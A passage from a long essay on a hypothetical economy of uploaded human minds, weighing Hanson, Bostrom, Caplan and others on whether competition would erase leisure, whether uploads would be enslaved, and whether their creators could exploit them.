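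The same evidence gives reasons for doubt. Many groups of animals have come to play less or not at all, and animals tend to play when food is adequate and stop under severe stress. The losses from play that Hanson quotes are for young animals, which have the most to learn, whereas uploads would start work as trained adults. He answers that humans keep youthful traits throughout life. But subsistence also differs between animals and uploads. A tiger that has eaten gains little by hunting for another six hours, so it loses almost nothing by resting, but an upload could sell those six hours.

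Bostrom considers whether play and art might survive as signals, since behaviour that only a fit or wealthy creature can sustain is hard to fake. He is sceptical because much animal display exists to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly could also verify its loyalty or skill more efficiently than by watching it dance, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive suits. Some signals, such as gang violence, are also not worth preserving.

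Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, supports Hanson with a broader argument. He discusses a society of competing AIs, though most of his reasoning would apply to uploads. He argues that if fierce competition destroyed everything good, it could not have produced us. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone, so selection favoured affection, play, and anger at cheats, which many other mammals share in some form. He adds that competition does not produce a single winning type, because when one kind of organism becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. This helps to explain why even plankton are so diverse.

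Bostrom's point about luck applies here, because anyone who looks back on human evolution must belong to a species for which it went well. The spread of cooperation among other animals is better evidence, since we could have evolved without it. Millidge also says that these values emerge only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories and something to gain from trade. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating will benefit them, so that they rely on rules like "do not steal". Uploads would meet some of these conditions, at least at first. But a copy that lasts an hour has only its clan's reputation to protect, and if auditors can read minds, nobody needs an honest character.

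### How much could minds change, and how quickly?

Hanson and Alexander disagree more about how much variation between minds selection could act on than about selection itself. Hanson claims only that uploads would play "at least during the early em era", and says he offers no long-term assurances. He assumes engineers can make only a few crude changes to a mind, because they would copy it without understanding it. Trying to remove its daydreams would probably damage its judgement.

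But people can change things they don't understand. Farmers changed cattle over thousands of years by breeding the animals they liked, without knowing about genes. Alexander notes that researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same mind and reload any that went wrong. If each trial took a month of the uploads' subjective time, a team running at a thousand times human speed could complete about 12,000 trials, one after another, in a calendar year.

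A commenter under Hanson's reply pointed out that if somebody edits an upload to do the same work with even 10 per cent less processing power, its copies can take over a whole industry. Edited lawyers would cost 0.9 an hour instead of 1, and once the price fell to 0.9 the unedited lawyers would be out of work. A hundred successive edits, each cutting costs by 1 per cent, would bring the cost of running a mind down to 37 per cent of the original. If any of those edits saved money by reducing the capacity for boredom or tenderness, market competition would not restore it.

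Alexander therefore has to assume that skill can be separated from the rest of a personality, so that an edited worker could lose her interest in philosophy without losing any of her ability. Hanson has to assume that it mostly can't be, or that the era ends before anyone learns how to do it. But the uploads would have a thousand years or more of subjective time to learn. Even if Hanson is right about the whole era, he doesn't say whether the minds that come after it will play.

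### Who could choose something else?

If competition did favour joyless minds, no single upload could do much about it. Uploads who refused to give up their hobbies would dwindle as those who gave them up multiplied. Bostrom considers preventing joyless minds from arising. Careful checking could eliminate copying errors, but minds also change as they learn and combine, and preventing that would mean keeping society from changing. Besides, some people alive today would happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure permanently.

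He prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, conscious minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it brought the greatest returns. He gives three reasons to think private spending would not be enough. Joyless agents who became powerful might rob the others or influence governments to do it for them. The hobbyists' own preferences might drift over time. And even if a million people all wanted joyful minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave the others to pay for them.

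A single country that adopted this tax would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that nearly everyone accepted and enforced. He does not claim that the dystopias would happen by default, and he warns that a singleton could become a permanent global tyranny. He also describes how some hobbyists might at first survive without a singleton. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, a few hobbyists might bargain their way into the winning side of a war and remain safe afterwards, though the winning alliance would then be a singleton.

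Assadi widens the question from joyless minds to any future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen, which he calls an evolutionary future. His example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had decided that humanity should farm. Competition could lock in such a future by making one set of practices permanently advantageous. It could also change what minds want, so that even if they later gained control of their future, they would choose by values that competition had shaped.

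He sees three possible escapes: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defence that lets a group ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of the three, its probability has a floor:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no lasting defensive advantage, given neither)

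With invented probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the floor is 21 per cent. Someone more hopeful, who puts each at 0.2, gets 0.8 per cent. But a low floor does not mean a low risk, because a world government might exist and still allow competition, or might eventually collapse. Assadi also points out that extinction would prevent all of this, so the chance of extinction lowers the total. The formula is more useful for working out what an optimist has to believe than for estimating the danger.

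Hanson leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, but he is suspicious of the wish to prevent one. In *the past and future of good and evil*, he says the belief that people must coordinate to protect shared values from competition comes from the habits of foragers, who lived in small bands. Even if he is right about the belief's origin, uploads might still need protecting.

The remedies have dangers of their own. Assadi quotes Caplan, who wrote that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Assadi therefore suggests that it may be better to promote coordination than world government. Fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya coordinated by dividing their waters into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves, and they could agree to it because they all wanted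 there to be fish the following year. Uploads who all regretted their lost leisure might reach a similar agreement to limit copying. But an upload who wants only more copies of herself would have no reason to agree to any limit, so the others would have to stop her by force.

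## Would uploaded workers be slaves?

Uploads could agree to limit copying or keep some leisure only if they, rather than an owner, made those decisions. Bryan Caplan expects most uploads to be owned, while Robin Hanson expects few to be. They disagree about history, economics, and who counts as a slave.

### What makes someone a slave

Under the Slavery Convention of 1926, a person is a slave if anyone exercises over them "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". In *Slavery Convention*, an introductory note for the United Nations, Jean Allain traces how later treaties, including the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, kept this definition.

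States no longer enforce ownership of people, so courts have to look for ownership in practice. *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* (2012), written by a group of lawyers, historians and campaigners, explains how. The test is whether one person controls another as he might control a possession, so tightly that she loses her liberty indefinitely. If he does, selling her, using her, borrowing against her, leaving her to an heir or disposing of her is evidence of slavery. Ordinary management is not evidence of slavery, since an employer can tell a worker what to do all day without possessing her. A Cambodian tribunal used a similar test in the appeal of Kaing Guek Eav, who ran a Khmer Rouge prison. According to the Case Matrix Network, the judges looked for signs that captors had reduced a person to a commodity.

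A company does not own an upload merely because it owns the computer she runs on, just as a landlord does not own his tenants. But an upload is also a file, so whoever holds both the file and the machine could sell her, pledge her as security for a loan or delete her, perhaps without her noticing. Under the guidelines, a host who prevents her from leaving may already possess her, even if he does none of these things. An upload who copies herself, keeps the copy's file and decides when it runs also possesses the copy, even if she is fond of it.

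Short-lived copies are hard to classify under the definition. A copy made to work for an hour knows when its service will end, so the service is not indefinite. But that hour is its whole life as a separate copy, and it has no chance to resign. Its employer also disposes of it afterwards, which the guidelines list as possible evidence of slavery.

The sociologist Orlando Patterson, who signed the guidelines, had earlier defined slavery without relying on property. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), he describes a slave as someone who is permanently and violently dominated by a master, has lost all recognised ties of birth, and is held in dishonour by society. He calls this loss of ties natal alienation. Slaves had parents and children, but no claim on them that a master had to respect. They were socially dead, in that they had no standing in society except through the master.

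A new copy would remember a mother and perhaps a husband. If the law treated it as equipment, it would have no claim on either, and no say in what happened to copies made from it. But Hanson expects it to belong to a clan of other copies who trust it and care about its reputation. A worker in such a clan would not be socially dead in Patterson's sense, even if it were poor, but it would be if someone stole it and ran it alone on a private server.

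### Pain, actions and income

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson takes an economist's approach and treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. He calls a person a slave when someone else owns all three, and describes four combinations in which owners have used or sold these rights.

Under full control, the owner dictates nearly everything the worker does and uses pain to force particular tasks, as with galley rowers and cotton pickers. The owner of an upload's hardware could give her one task after another and activate her pain circuits whenever she slowed down. Under mixed control, the worker decides how to do the job, seldom suffers pain and keeps some of what she earns. Masters often treated domestic and skilled slaves this way, and some of those slaves eventually bought their freedom. An upload lawyer might draft contracts as she saw fit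 and receive extra running time as a bonus. Hanson observes that free employees sell a similar package of rights for short periods and differ mainly in how easily they can change jobs. An upload can change jobs only if her host releases her file.

The debt package leaves the worker free to choose her job and home as long as she repays a loan. In the earlier example of the contract lawyers, each copy's share of the training cost was 10. A copy who could save only 0.001 an hour would need 10,000 hours to repay that, or nearly fourteen months without a break. Depending on its terms, this could be an ordinary loan or debt bondage. As Allain's note explains, a 1956 treaty defines debt bondage as pledging one's labour for a debt when the creditor does not count the reasonable value of the work towards repayment, or when the length and nature of the work are not fixed.

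Under Hanson's fourth package, ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker and her associates. Clans would presumably pay to recover stolen members. But someone who had stolen an upload, unlike a kidnapper of humans, could sell her back and keep a duplicate, and the clan would have no easy way to check.

Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery. He finds the other packages much closer to what free people choose, and not strongly objectionable when people do choose them. The legal test is stricter about control, because a well-paid domestic slave is still a slave if her master possesses her. In another respect Hanson's usage is broader than the historians'. He gives indentured servitude as an example of people selling themselves into slavery for a limited time. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that he knew of no historian who regards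 the two as equivalent. (Hansen is an economic historian, and his name differs from Hanson's by one letter.)

### Caplan's five steps

Hanson had at first attributed to Caplan the view that all uploads would be slaves with no human personality. Caplan answered in July 2016 that he would say only that "a large majority" would effectively be slaves, with little personality. He gave his reasons in five steps:

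1. Most humans would not see uploads as human, so their laws would not either. Human empathy exists mainly to help humans cooperate with one another.
2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of the options.
3. Apart from those barriers, employers have only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that they do not know how much each worker can do. Employers of uploads could also choose docile people to copy.
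4. Copying would remove this ignorance. An owner could run a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieved. He could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain if it did less.
5. Nothing later would loosen the owners' control. Kinder treatment would cost more as the upload economy grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

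Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, so he regards this as an excellent outcome for humans. He also doesn't fear that uploads would seize human property. In his first review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he says that this danger follows from Hanson's assumptions, but that real uploads would be too docile to threaten anyone.

Caplan defends the first step by predicting that people would treat uploads even worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. As evidence, he cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change as soon as somebody turns out to be a machine. A reader replied with a short story about a person wracked with guilt after hurting a robot that shrieked. Surveys of real people are better evidence than either. But a weaker claim would be enough for the rest of the argument, because masters have usually known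 that their slaves were human, and recognising uploads as human would not by itself stop anyone from owning them.

Hanson disputes the second step in *Caplan Debate Status*. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, he argues, the first people scanned either expect decent treatment, in which case some humans do regard uploads as people, or are killed against their will. He expects the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, living in a world that forbids slavery. Such people would presumably insist on good terms.

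This makes slavery less likely at the start, but a promise to a volunteer binds only those who made it and can still be held to it. It would not bind a thief who stole the file ten years later. A third group, people who had their brains preserved at death in the hope of revival, could not negotiate with whoever eventually scanned them. Hanson admits that attitudes might change, and that if the law allowed slavery and even one productive upload became a slave, copies of it could fill every job for which slaves were wanted.

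### What the historical record shows

Hanson's most direct reply is that few societies have enslaved most of their workers. He writes that foragers kept no slaves, and that even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the US South. He says about 0.3 per cent of the world's people are slaves today, mostly in debt bondage.

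Hanson's figure for the share of slaves in the South's population is too low. Hansen points out that slaves made up as much as 57 per cent of the population in South Carolina and at least 25 per cent in Tennessee. The 1860 census counted about 3.95 million slaves, or about 32 per cent of the population of the fifteen slave states. Hanson's figure is close to the share for the whole country, which was about 13 per cent. Hansen does not dispute the Roman figure.

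Hanson's general claim survives the correction, because a third is still a minority. The correction is a bigger problem for his assurance that slavery would remain marginal in a rich commercial economy. South Carolina had courts, banks and access to world markets, and most of its people were slaves. Hanson lists better credit as one of the things that discourage slavery. He suggests that failures in credit markets may explain why Southern masters did not convert their slaves' status into debt, though he thinks it more plausible that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replies that historians have documented well-developed credit markets that helped planters buy slaves. Uploads would often need loans to pay for copying, and a lender might well demand the copy's own file as security. Under the Bellagio–Harvard guidelines, using a person as collateral may itself be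 evidence of slavery.

Historical shares of slaves are also a poor guide to uploads because they depended on how masters obtained slaves. By Hanson's account, most slaves came from war. Interest rates were usually too high for it to be worth raising a child for future labour, so slave populations tended to shrink until another war replenished them. The US South was unusual in raising long-lived slaves from birth. Caplan accepts that wars limited the supply of human slaves, and he does not think most people today would be slaves even if nobody felt any sympathy for strangers. But an upload's owner can get another worker by copying the upload, without a war or twenty years of childcare. As Hanson also acknowledges, the share of slaves among uploads would depend mainly on whether employers had any use for slaves.

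### Pain and careful work

Hanson expects most employers would not enslave uploaded workers. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he argues that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Workers who have to be creative, think carefully or persuade others need different motives. Uploads would be copies of some of the most productive people alive, and he doubts that torture would make such people more productive in the long run.

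In his 1984 article *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Stefano Fenoaltea built an economic model that compares supervision and pain with ordinary rewards, both in work that mainly requires effort and in work that mainly requires care. An overseer can frighten a man into rowing hard and see whether he does, but a frightened lawyer may overlook a clause, and her master may not find out until a client sues. So pain suits effort-intensive work better, and masters have more reason to offer rewards, including eventual freedom, when the work demands care.

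This explains how masters treated different slaves, but not why some people were slaves and others weren't. Complex work gives an owner a reason to reward an enslaved lawyer, but it gives him a reason to free her only if rewards work much better on someone who is free to leave. Hanson does claim that slavery hurts motivation and that debt should serve employers well enough, but his point about pain cannot establish this by itself, because mixed control also uses little pain.

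Caplan objects that the rarity of pain in modern workplaces proves nothing, because free workers would quit if employers used it. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time. Hanson replies that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity, and Caplan concedes that it was normally low. The scientists' success shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that fear helped. American scientists had built a bomb four years earlier without a similar threat, though with far more money.

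Caplan's fourth step is his most original because it relies on testing duplicates of a slave, which no master of human slaves could do. He thinks masters treated artisans and city slaves better because they did not know how much these slaves could produce. Tests on copies would tell an owner how many standard contracts a lawyer could draft in a day, and he could punish any copy who drafted fewer. But this threat could be exact only for work that repeats. If a client wanted an unusual contract, the only way to find out how well the lawyer could draft it would be to have a copy draft it, and then the work would be done.

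If fear makes people careless, the tests would also measure the wrong thing, because the owner would be basing the target on how well terrified lawyers draft. A more sensible owner would threaten some copies, offer others bonuses, and then use whichever method earned more. Hanson's incentives might do better, but the owner would still have complete control.

According to Hanson, Caplan predicted docile uploads who would never disagree with one another and would form groups only when ordered to. Hanson reports that personality researchers class docility under passivity, which goes with being neurotic, agreeable and less open to new experience. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests better work in most jobs. Hanson adds in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots.

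Caplan answers that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners save the expense of torturing and frightening them, which is why American owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson found no data on what buyers paid for docility, but he found that they paid more for slaves guaranteed not to run away, which is close to the same thing. This supports Caplan's claim that owners would select for obedience, but not his claim that the workers would have little personality, because an ambitious, talkative lawyer who never considers leaving would also suit an owner.

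### When owning a worker pays

Even a productive slave may not be worth owning if free workers are cheap. The economist Evsey Domar developed this idea from Russian history in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. During that century the state needed a large army and gave its soldiers land to live on, but land was plentiful and peasants were moving away to newly conquered territory. Landowners bid against one another for workers and had to pay nearly everything the land produced in wages. They could live off their estates only if the government stopped the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two of them can.

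Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested the idea with data from 1757 on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia and found that, on balance, more land per worker meant more coercion. But scarce labour alone is not enough to produce serfdom. The Black Death killed a large part of England's population after 1348, and serfdom did not return there. Domar admits that his hypothesis cannot explain this and offers a political explanation. Landowners who had lost most of their peasants would have wanted to attract others, while those who had lost few wanted to keep theirs, so they could not unite behind a law to stop peasants from moving.

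For an individual owner, Domar's reasoning comes down to a comparison. Let P be what a worker produces and W what the worker costs, with *f* for free and *s* for slave. An owner gains by replacing a slave with a free worker only if

P*f* − P*s* > W*f* − W*s*

A free worker is more profitable than a slave only if her extra output exceeds her extra cost. The cost of a slave includes supervision. When population growth pushes wages down to subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. Landowners can then live on rent instead of owning people, which Domar says "becomes pointless".

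The same would apply to uploads, with hardware in place of land. A reader's comment under Hanson's post on slavery illustrates this with an upload who earns 0.1 per cent above subsistence. Suppose again that she costs 1 an hour to run. If she is free, she produces 1.001 an hour and receives all of it as wages. An owner who paid only her running costs would gain at most 0.001 an hour, before paying for supervision. If one upload supervised a thousand slaves, supervision would cost 0.001 per slave, which is the entire gain. If supervision cost half as much, the owner would still lose money if her resentment reduced her output by more than about 0.05 per cent.

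The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 per cent. Hanson's own forecast allows wages up to about four times running costs, and the first upload lawyer in the earlier example earned 100 an hour. Before paying for supervision, an owner would face these possibilities:

| Free upload's hourly wage | Most an owner could gain per hour | Fall in output that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
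| 1.01 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.10 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 100 | 99 | 99% |

At a wage of 4, slavery would be profitable even if a slave produced only a third as much as a free worker, as long as supervision cost less than about 0.33 an hour. The motive to enslave uploads would be strongest early on, while capable uploads were rare and humans were still deciding their legal status. It would remain strong wherever a clan kept its wages high by limiting its numbers, because anyone who stole one copy could make as many competitors as they had hardware to run. Those competitors would then lower both the price of the work and the profit from owning them.

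Slavery might have become established by then. Domar warns that serfdom can long outlive the shortage that caused it, and that governments have even imposed it where land was no longer free. Some owners keep slaves for prestige. In Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's standing depends more on how many "souls" he owns than on the size of his estate. Domar thinks this way of judging landowners had probably outlived its cause.

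The example also assumes that slaves and free uploads need the same things to live on. A free worker's wage can fall only to the least that some capable person will accept, but an owner can spend less than that on a slave. If all free uploads insisted on breaks, while an owner could replace his tired slaves with rested copies every hour, his advantage would be the roughly 10 per cent worked out earlier, not 0.1 per cent. This advantage would disappear if enough talented uploads volunteered for the same treatment.

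Hanson also argues that in past societies, people with nothing sometimes sold themselves or their children to avoid starving, but an upload who cannot pay for her hardware can run more slowly and remain free. An upload whose income covered only half her running costs might run at about half speed, provided that her income did not fall with her speed, as it would not if she lived on savings or a pension. A worker paid by the task would earn half as much at half speed, and would be no better able to pay.

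### Power without cruelty

Cheap labour weakens the motive for taking an upload's wages, but it does little to limit a host's power over her. Suppose a company pays its uploads double their running costs, gives them long holidays and has never hurt one. It also holds their files and owns the machines they run on, and no law restricts what it does with either. It could pause a lawyer tonight and restart her in fifty years, when her friends were gone. It could run ten thousand more of her without asking, or edit her so that she no longer objected. She always has reason to keep the company happy, even though it has never threatened her. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, and their usual example is a slave whose master happens to be kind.

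An upload's owner could have more control than human slaveholders ever had. Human slaves could hide, work slowly, break tools or run away, and they could keep their plans to themselves. An upload's owner could question a copy of her under pressure to find out whether she meant to escape, then reload her from a backup made before she had the idea. Hanson lists easier monitoring and fewer chances of escape as the only two trends he can think of that favour slavery, and he expects both to continue among uploads. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, asked whether control of the hardware would make revolt impossible. It probably would if one owner controlled all the hardware.

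Supervising a worker's every hour costs money, but an owner can keep the power to pause her for almost nothing, so he would have little financial reason to give it up, even if he rarely used it. He might also enjoy having it. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson describes reading a collection of advice that Southern slave owners wrote for one another in the mid-1800s. He had thought slavery's main harm in the South came from using pain to get more work out of people in simple jobs, and the advice made him rethink that. The post, as quoted by a reader, says dominant groups justify their rules as help when they are "actually more trying to display their dominance". The masters were describing their own conduct and had reasons to flatter themselves. But if some of their rules did nothing for output, low profits would not have led them to drop those rules.

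Every upload has to run on a computer, and depending on a host need not make her a slave. Human tenants depend on landlords, but they can move out, and the law forbids landlords to lock them in. An upload would be in a similar position if she could choose among several hosts, and if each had to release her file on request and erase its own copy. This protection would fail if her old host secretly kept a duplicate. One copy of her would work for a new employer, while another, who also remembered deciding to leave, would wake up on the old host's computer.

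## Can someone be exploited by the arrangement that brought them into existence?

An upload who can move her file to another host is not a slave, but she may still work every hour she runs for pay that only covers her running costs. Hanson insists on this difference, writing in the comments under *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's post on Bostrom's book, that the typical poor person in history did not live like a slave. That may be true, but an employer can take unfair advantage of a worker, and so exploit her, without enslaving her.

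An employer who has an upload made to do a job has a defence that other employers lack. He can argue that she has no grounds for complaint, because her life is worth living and she would never have existed without the job. On this view, she has lost nothing by the arrangement and gained a life.

The defence draws on the non-identity problem. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, even a split second's delay would probably have produced somebody else. Shiller's comparison with the climate relied on the same fact. A reckless policy changes who is born, so it is not worse for the people born because of it, as long as their lives are worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a common belief that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If that belief is correct, it is difficult to say what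 is wrong with the policy.

Copies are different because their identity does not depend on the timing of a conception. An employer who starts a copy of a lawyer could have started the same file at the same moment and paid her twice as much. Clark Wolf, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, argues that even a human child could have been born either impaired or healthy and still been the same child, because our standards for sameness are too vague to rule it out. That is hard to believe when the children would come from different eggs and sperm, but a copy's wage does not raise this difficulty, since the employer runs the same file either way.

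So the employer can say only that he would not have made this upload on better terms, not that she could not have existed on them. Some of the philosopher David Heyd's writing suggests that this is enough, because people who were free not to create someone cannot make that person worse off by how they create them. That would excuse an employer who could have removed a copy's constant headache before starting her, at no cost, but did not. David Boonin's narrower version of the defence applies only when the person created could not have existed in a better condition. It would help the employer only if higher pay would have meant not making her at all, which depends on the market.

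### The slave child

The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and sell him at birth to a wealthy man as a slave for $50,000. The child suffers, but his life is worth living, and if the couple had refused, they would have had a different child or none. Kavka called their conduct "outrageous".

Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, finds two reasons in Kavka's article. The first is that a slave's life falls below a minimum that every life should reach. The second is that the parents use their power over whether the child will live to extort unfair terms from him. The child might have accepted those terms if somebody could have asked him, but that would not make them fair, just as a thirsty man's agreement to pay a fortune for water his neighbour finds in a drought would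 not make the price fair.

The second reason matters because it distinguishes Kavka's couple from parents who are slaves themselves, cannot escape, and know that any child they have will be a slave too. Their child's life will be just as bad as in Kavka's case, yet few people would say that they wrong him. Both couples break a rule against creating lives below the minimum, but only Kavka's couple breaks a rule against exploitation, because the enslaved parents take nothing from their child. Rendall makes a similar point about a poor couple whose daughter will have to work from the age of fourteen to help support the family. Nobody would condemn them for having her, unless they spent her earnings on luxuries for themselves. By the same reasoning, an upload who makes a copy because neither could pay the rent alone treats her better than one who retires on what the copy earns.

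Parfit took Kavka to be objecting that the couple use the child as a means to an end. He replied that this cannot explain what is wrong with using up the world's resources, since people alive now make no use of people born centuries later. He concluded instead that the principle that solves the problem "will not take a person-affecting form". On this view, what matters is that the couple could have had a free child whose life would have gone better, even though it would have been a different child. Applied to uploads, this view gives an employer a reason to create better-off copies instead of worse-off ones, but it does not give any particular upload a complaint.

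Some philosophers accept that the slave child has no complaint against the couple. Boonin suggests that people condemn the couple out of habit, because in ordinary life a person who is badly off has usually been harmed by something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that philosophers have clearly distinguished being badly off from being harmed since Parfit, and still think such choices wrong. Corey Katz reaches a conclusion close to Boonin's using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act wrongs someone if it cannot be justified to her on grounds she could not reasonably reject. Katz argues that an actual person would weigh the bad things in her life against the good things she has only because she exists, and could reasonably find her treatment justifiable. His argument is stronger for the decision to create her than for anything that happens to her later.

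### When both sides gain

People can exploit others while making them better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if she had met nobody, but worse off than if the seller had charged a fair price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer holds that the seller exploits her because she gains less than she should. An upload might likewise be glad to exist and still receive less than she should.

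One objection to this is what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. It holds that if one person has every right not to deal with another, then dealing cannot be worse than not dealing, provided both gain, both consent and nobody else suffers. For example, people seldom blame those who stay at home after a hurricane. It therefore seems odd to blame someone who drives in with generators and sells them at a high price to willing buyers, since he at least helps somebody.

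Parfit's *Acts and Outcomes* (1996) gives a counterexample. Suppose you could save a stranger's arm only by making a great sacrifice. You may refuse. But if you are willing to make that sacrifice, and it could save both his arms, it would be wrong to save only one. Saving one arm would then be worse than saving neither, since acting wrongly is worse than acting permissibly, even though the stranger would much rather keep an arm. Parfit (1979) had already challenged a similar step in Charles Fried's reasoning, using the case of a rescuer who saves one stranger, for no reason, when the same sacrifice would have saved five. Nobody could have criticised the rescuer for saving no one, but his choice is still perverse.

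An employer can answer that the rescuer gives up nothing by saving the second arm, whereas somebody has to pay for any increase in an upload's wage. Wertheimer's example of marriage fits the upload better. Nobody has a duty to marry, but a husband who leaves all the housework to his wife cannot excuse himself by saying that she prefers this marriage to none. Doing his half would take time, but he still owes it to her because people who cooperate owe each other a fair division of what they gain.

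Someone who wants to keep the non-worseness claim can instead say that people who stay at home when they could have sold generators to hurricane victims also deserve some blame. This reply works badly for uploads, because it would imply that failing to create them is also wrong.

The claim may not apply to creating uploads. It requires consent, and nobody can consent before she exists, though a copy would remember her original's consent. It also requires both sides to gain, and Heyd denies that anyone can compare existing with never existing. If Heyd is right, nobody can say that the employer harmed or benefited the upload by creating her.

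### Who gets the 99?

Suppose a thousand clients each want one hour of an upload's work and would pay up to 100 for it. Running a copy for an hour costs 1, and she earns 1. Each hour creates a surplus of 99, the difference between its value to the client and the cost of running her.

If one company holds the only suitable file, it can charge 100 and keep the 99. If many companies can make equally good copies, they will undercut one another until an hour sells for 1. Each company then takes in 1 and pays out 1, and the clients keep the 99. The copy earns the same either way. She would do better if her clan were the only one with the skill and controlled its own files.

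| Who sells without competition | Price of an hour | Client's gain | Company's gain | Copy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| One company | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| One company that shares equally | 100 | 0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| One clan | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The monopolist pays the copy 1 an hour and gains 99 from her work. It could pay her 50.5 and still make 49.5, so it cannot use Boonin's defence that better pay would have prevented her from existing. A company with many rivals can use that defence, because it gains nothing from her work and would lose money if it paid her even 2.

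Wertheimer holds that a fair price is roughly what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's weakness. If plenty of capable uploads would accept 1, the competitive wage is 1, and the monopolist pays it. On this test, the monopolist's victims are not the uploads but the clients, who pay 100 for work that would otherwise sell for 1. Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Ruth Sample finds the test too conservative. It can be used to condemn an employer who pays less than the going rate, but not the going rate itself.

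An equal-shares test gives the wrong answer in the hiker's case, even though dividing the surplus equally sounds fairer. If she values her life at $1 million, she receives about 99.9 per cent of the gain from buying the water, so the test would imply that she exploits the seller. The same problem arises for an upload. If an hour of being alive is worth 1,000 to her, she receives 1,000 of a total gain of 1,099 even when the monopolist keeps all the money. To argue that she gets too little, one must exclude the value of her existence from her pay, just as parents may not charge a grown child for having been born.

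Rendall tries to apply the market test to creation itself. Parents can choose which child to have, but a child can come only from those parents, so they have a monopoly. If possible children could shop around, they would easily find parents who did not want to sell them. He considers the objection that possible children are infinitely many and would bid away their freedom in order to be born. He answers that most parents don't want to take that freedom, because part of what they get from having children is seeing them do well. Employers, however, do want an upload's labour, and with no limit on possible copies, the bidding would end at 1. So the argument applies to an upload whose maker owes her what parents owe a child, but not to one whose maker is only her employer, which is what the employer's defence assumes he is.

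### Exploitation without an exploiter

Under full competition, it is hard to say who exploits the copy. The company makes no profit. The client gains 99, but may never have met her or learned what she earns. Neoclassical economists such as Joan Robinson define exploitation as paying a worker less than her work adds to output. They would find none here, because an hour of the copy's work sells for exactly what she earns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a definition should not settle whether competitive markets can exploit people.

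Benjamin Ferguson adds a condition about blame. He argues that an exploiter must gain unfairly and must also believe, or have good reason to believe, that the gain wrongs the other person. A client who did not know why legal work had become so cheap would not meet this condition, but one who had read about the copies might.

Other writers look for exploitation in the whole economy. The economist John Roemer asks whether workers would be better off, and owners worse off, if the workers left with an equal share of society's productive property. Uploads who rent their machines from humans would clearly count as exploited by this test, because with a share of the machines they could stop paying rent. But the test assumes that each new copy is entitled to a share as soon as she exists. If so, an upload could take property from everyone else by copying herself.

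A government could try to correct the division of the gains without blaming anybody. It might tax the client 49 for each hour of work and give the money to the copy who did it, leaving the client with a gain of 50. But other copies would then offer to work for less than their running costs to collect the 49, and the price of an hour would fall until clients had recovered most of the tax. The copies would keep the money only if the government also set a minimum wage or limited the number of copies.

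### Domination and disrespect

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis thinks exploitation is a form of domination and need not involve an unfair price. On his account, one person exploits another when he enriches himself by getting her to treat his power over her as a reason to do something. A host exploits a lawyer if he gets extra work out of her by letting her know that he could pause her, even if he pays her 50 an hour. Clan members who own their machines and earn 1 an hour each do not exploit one another.

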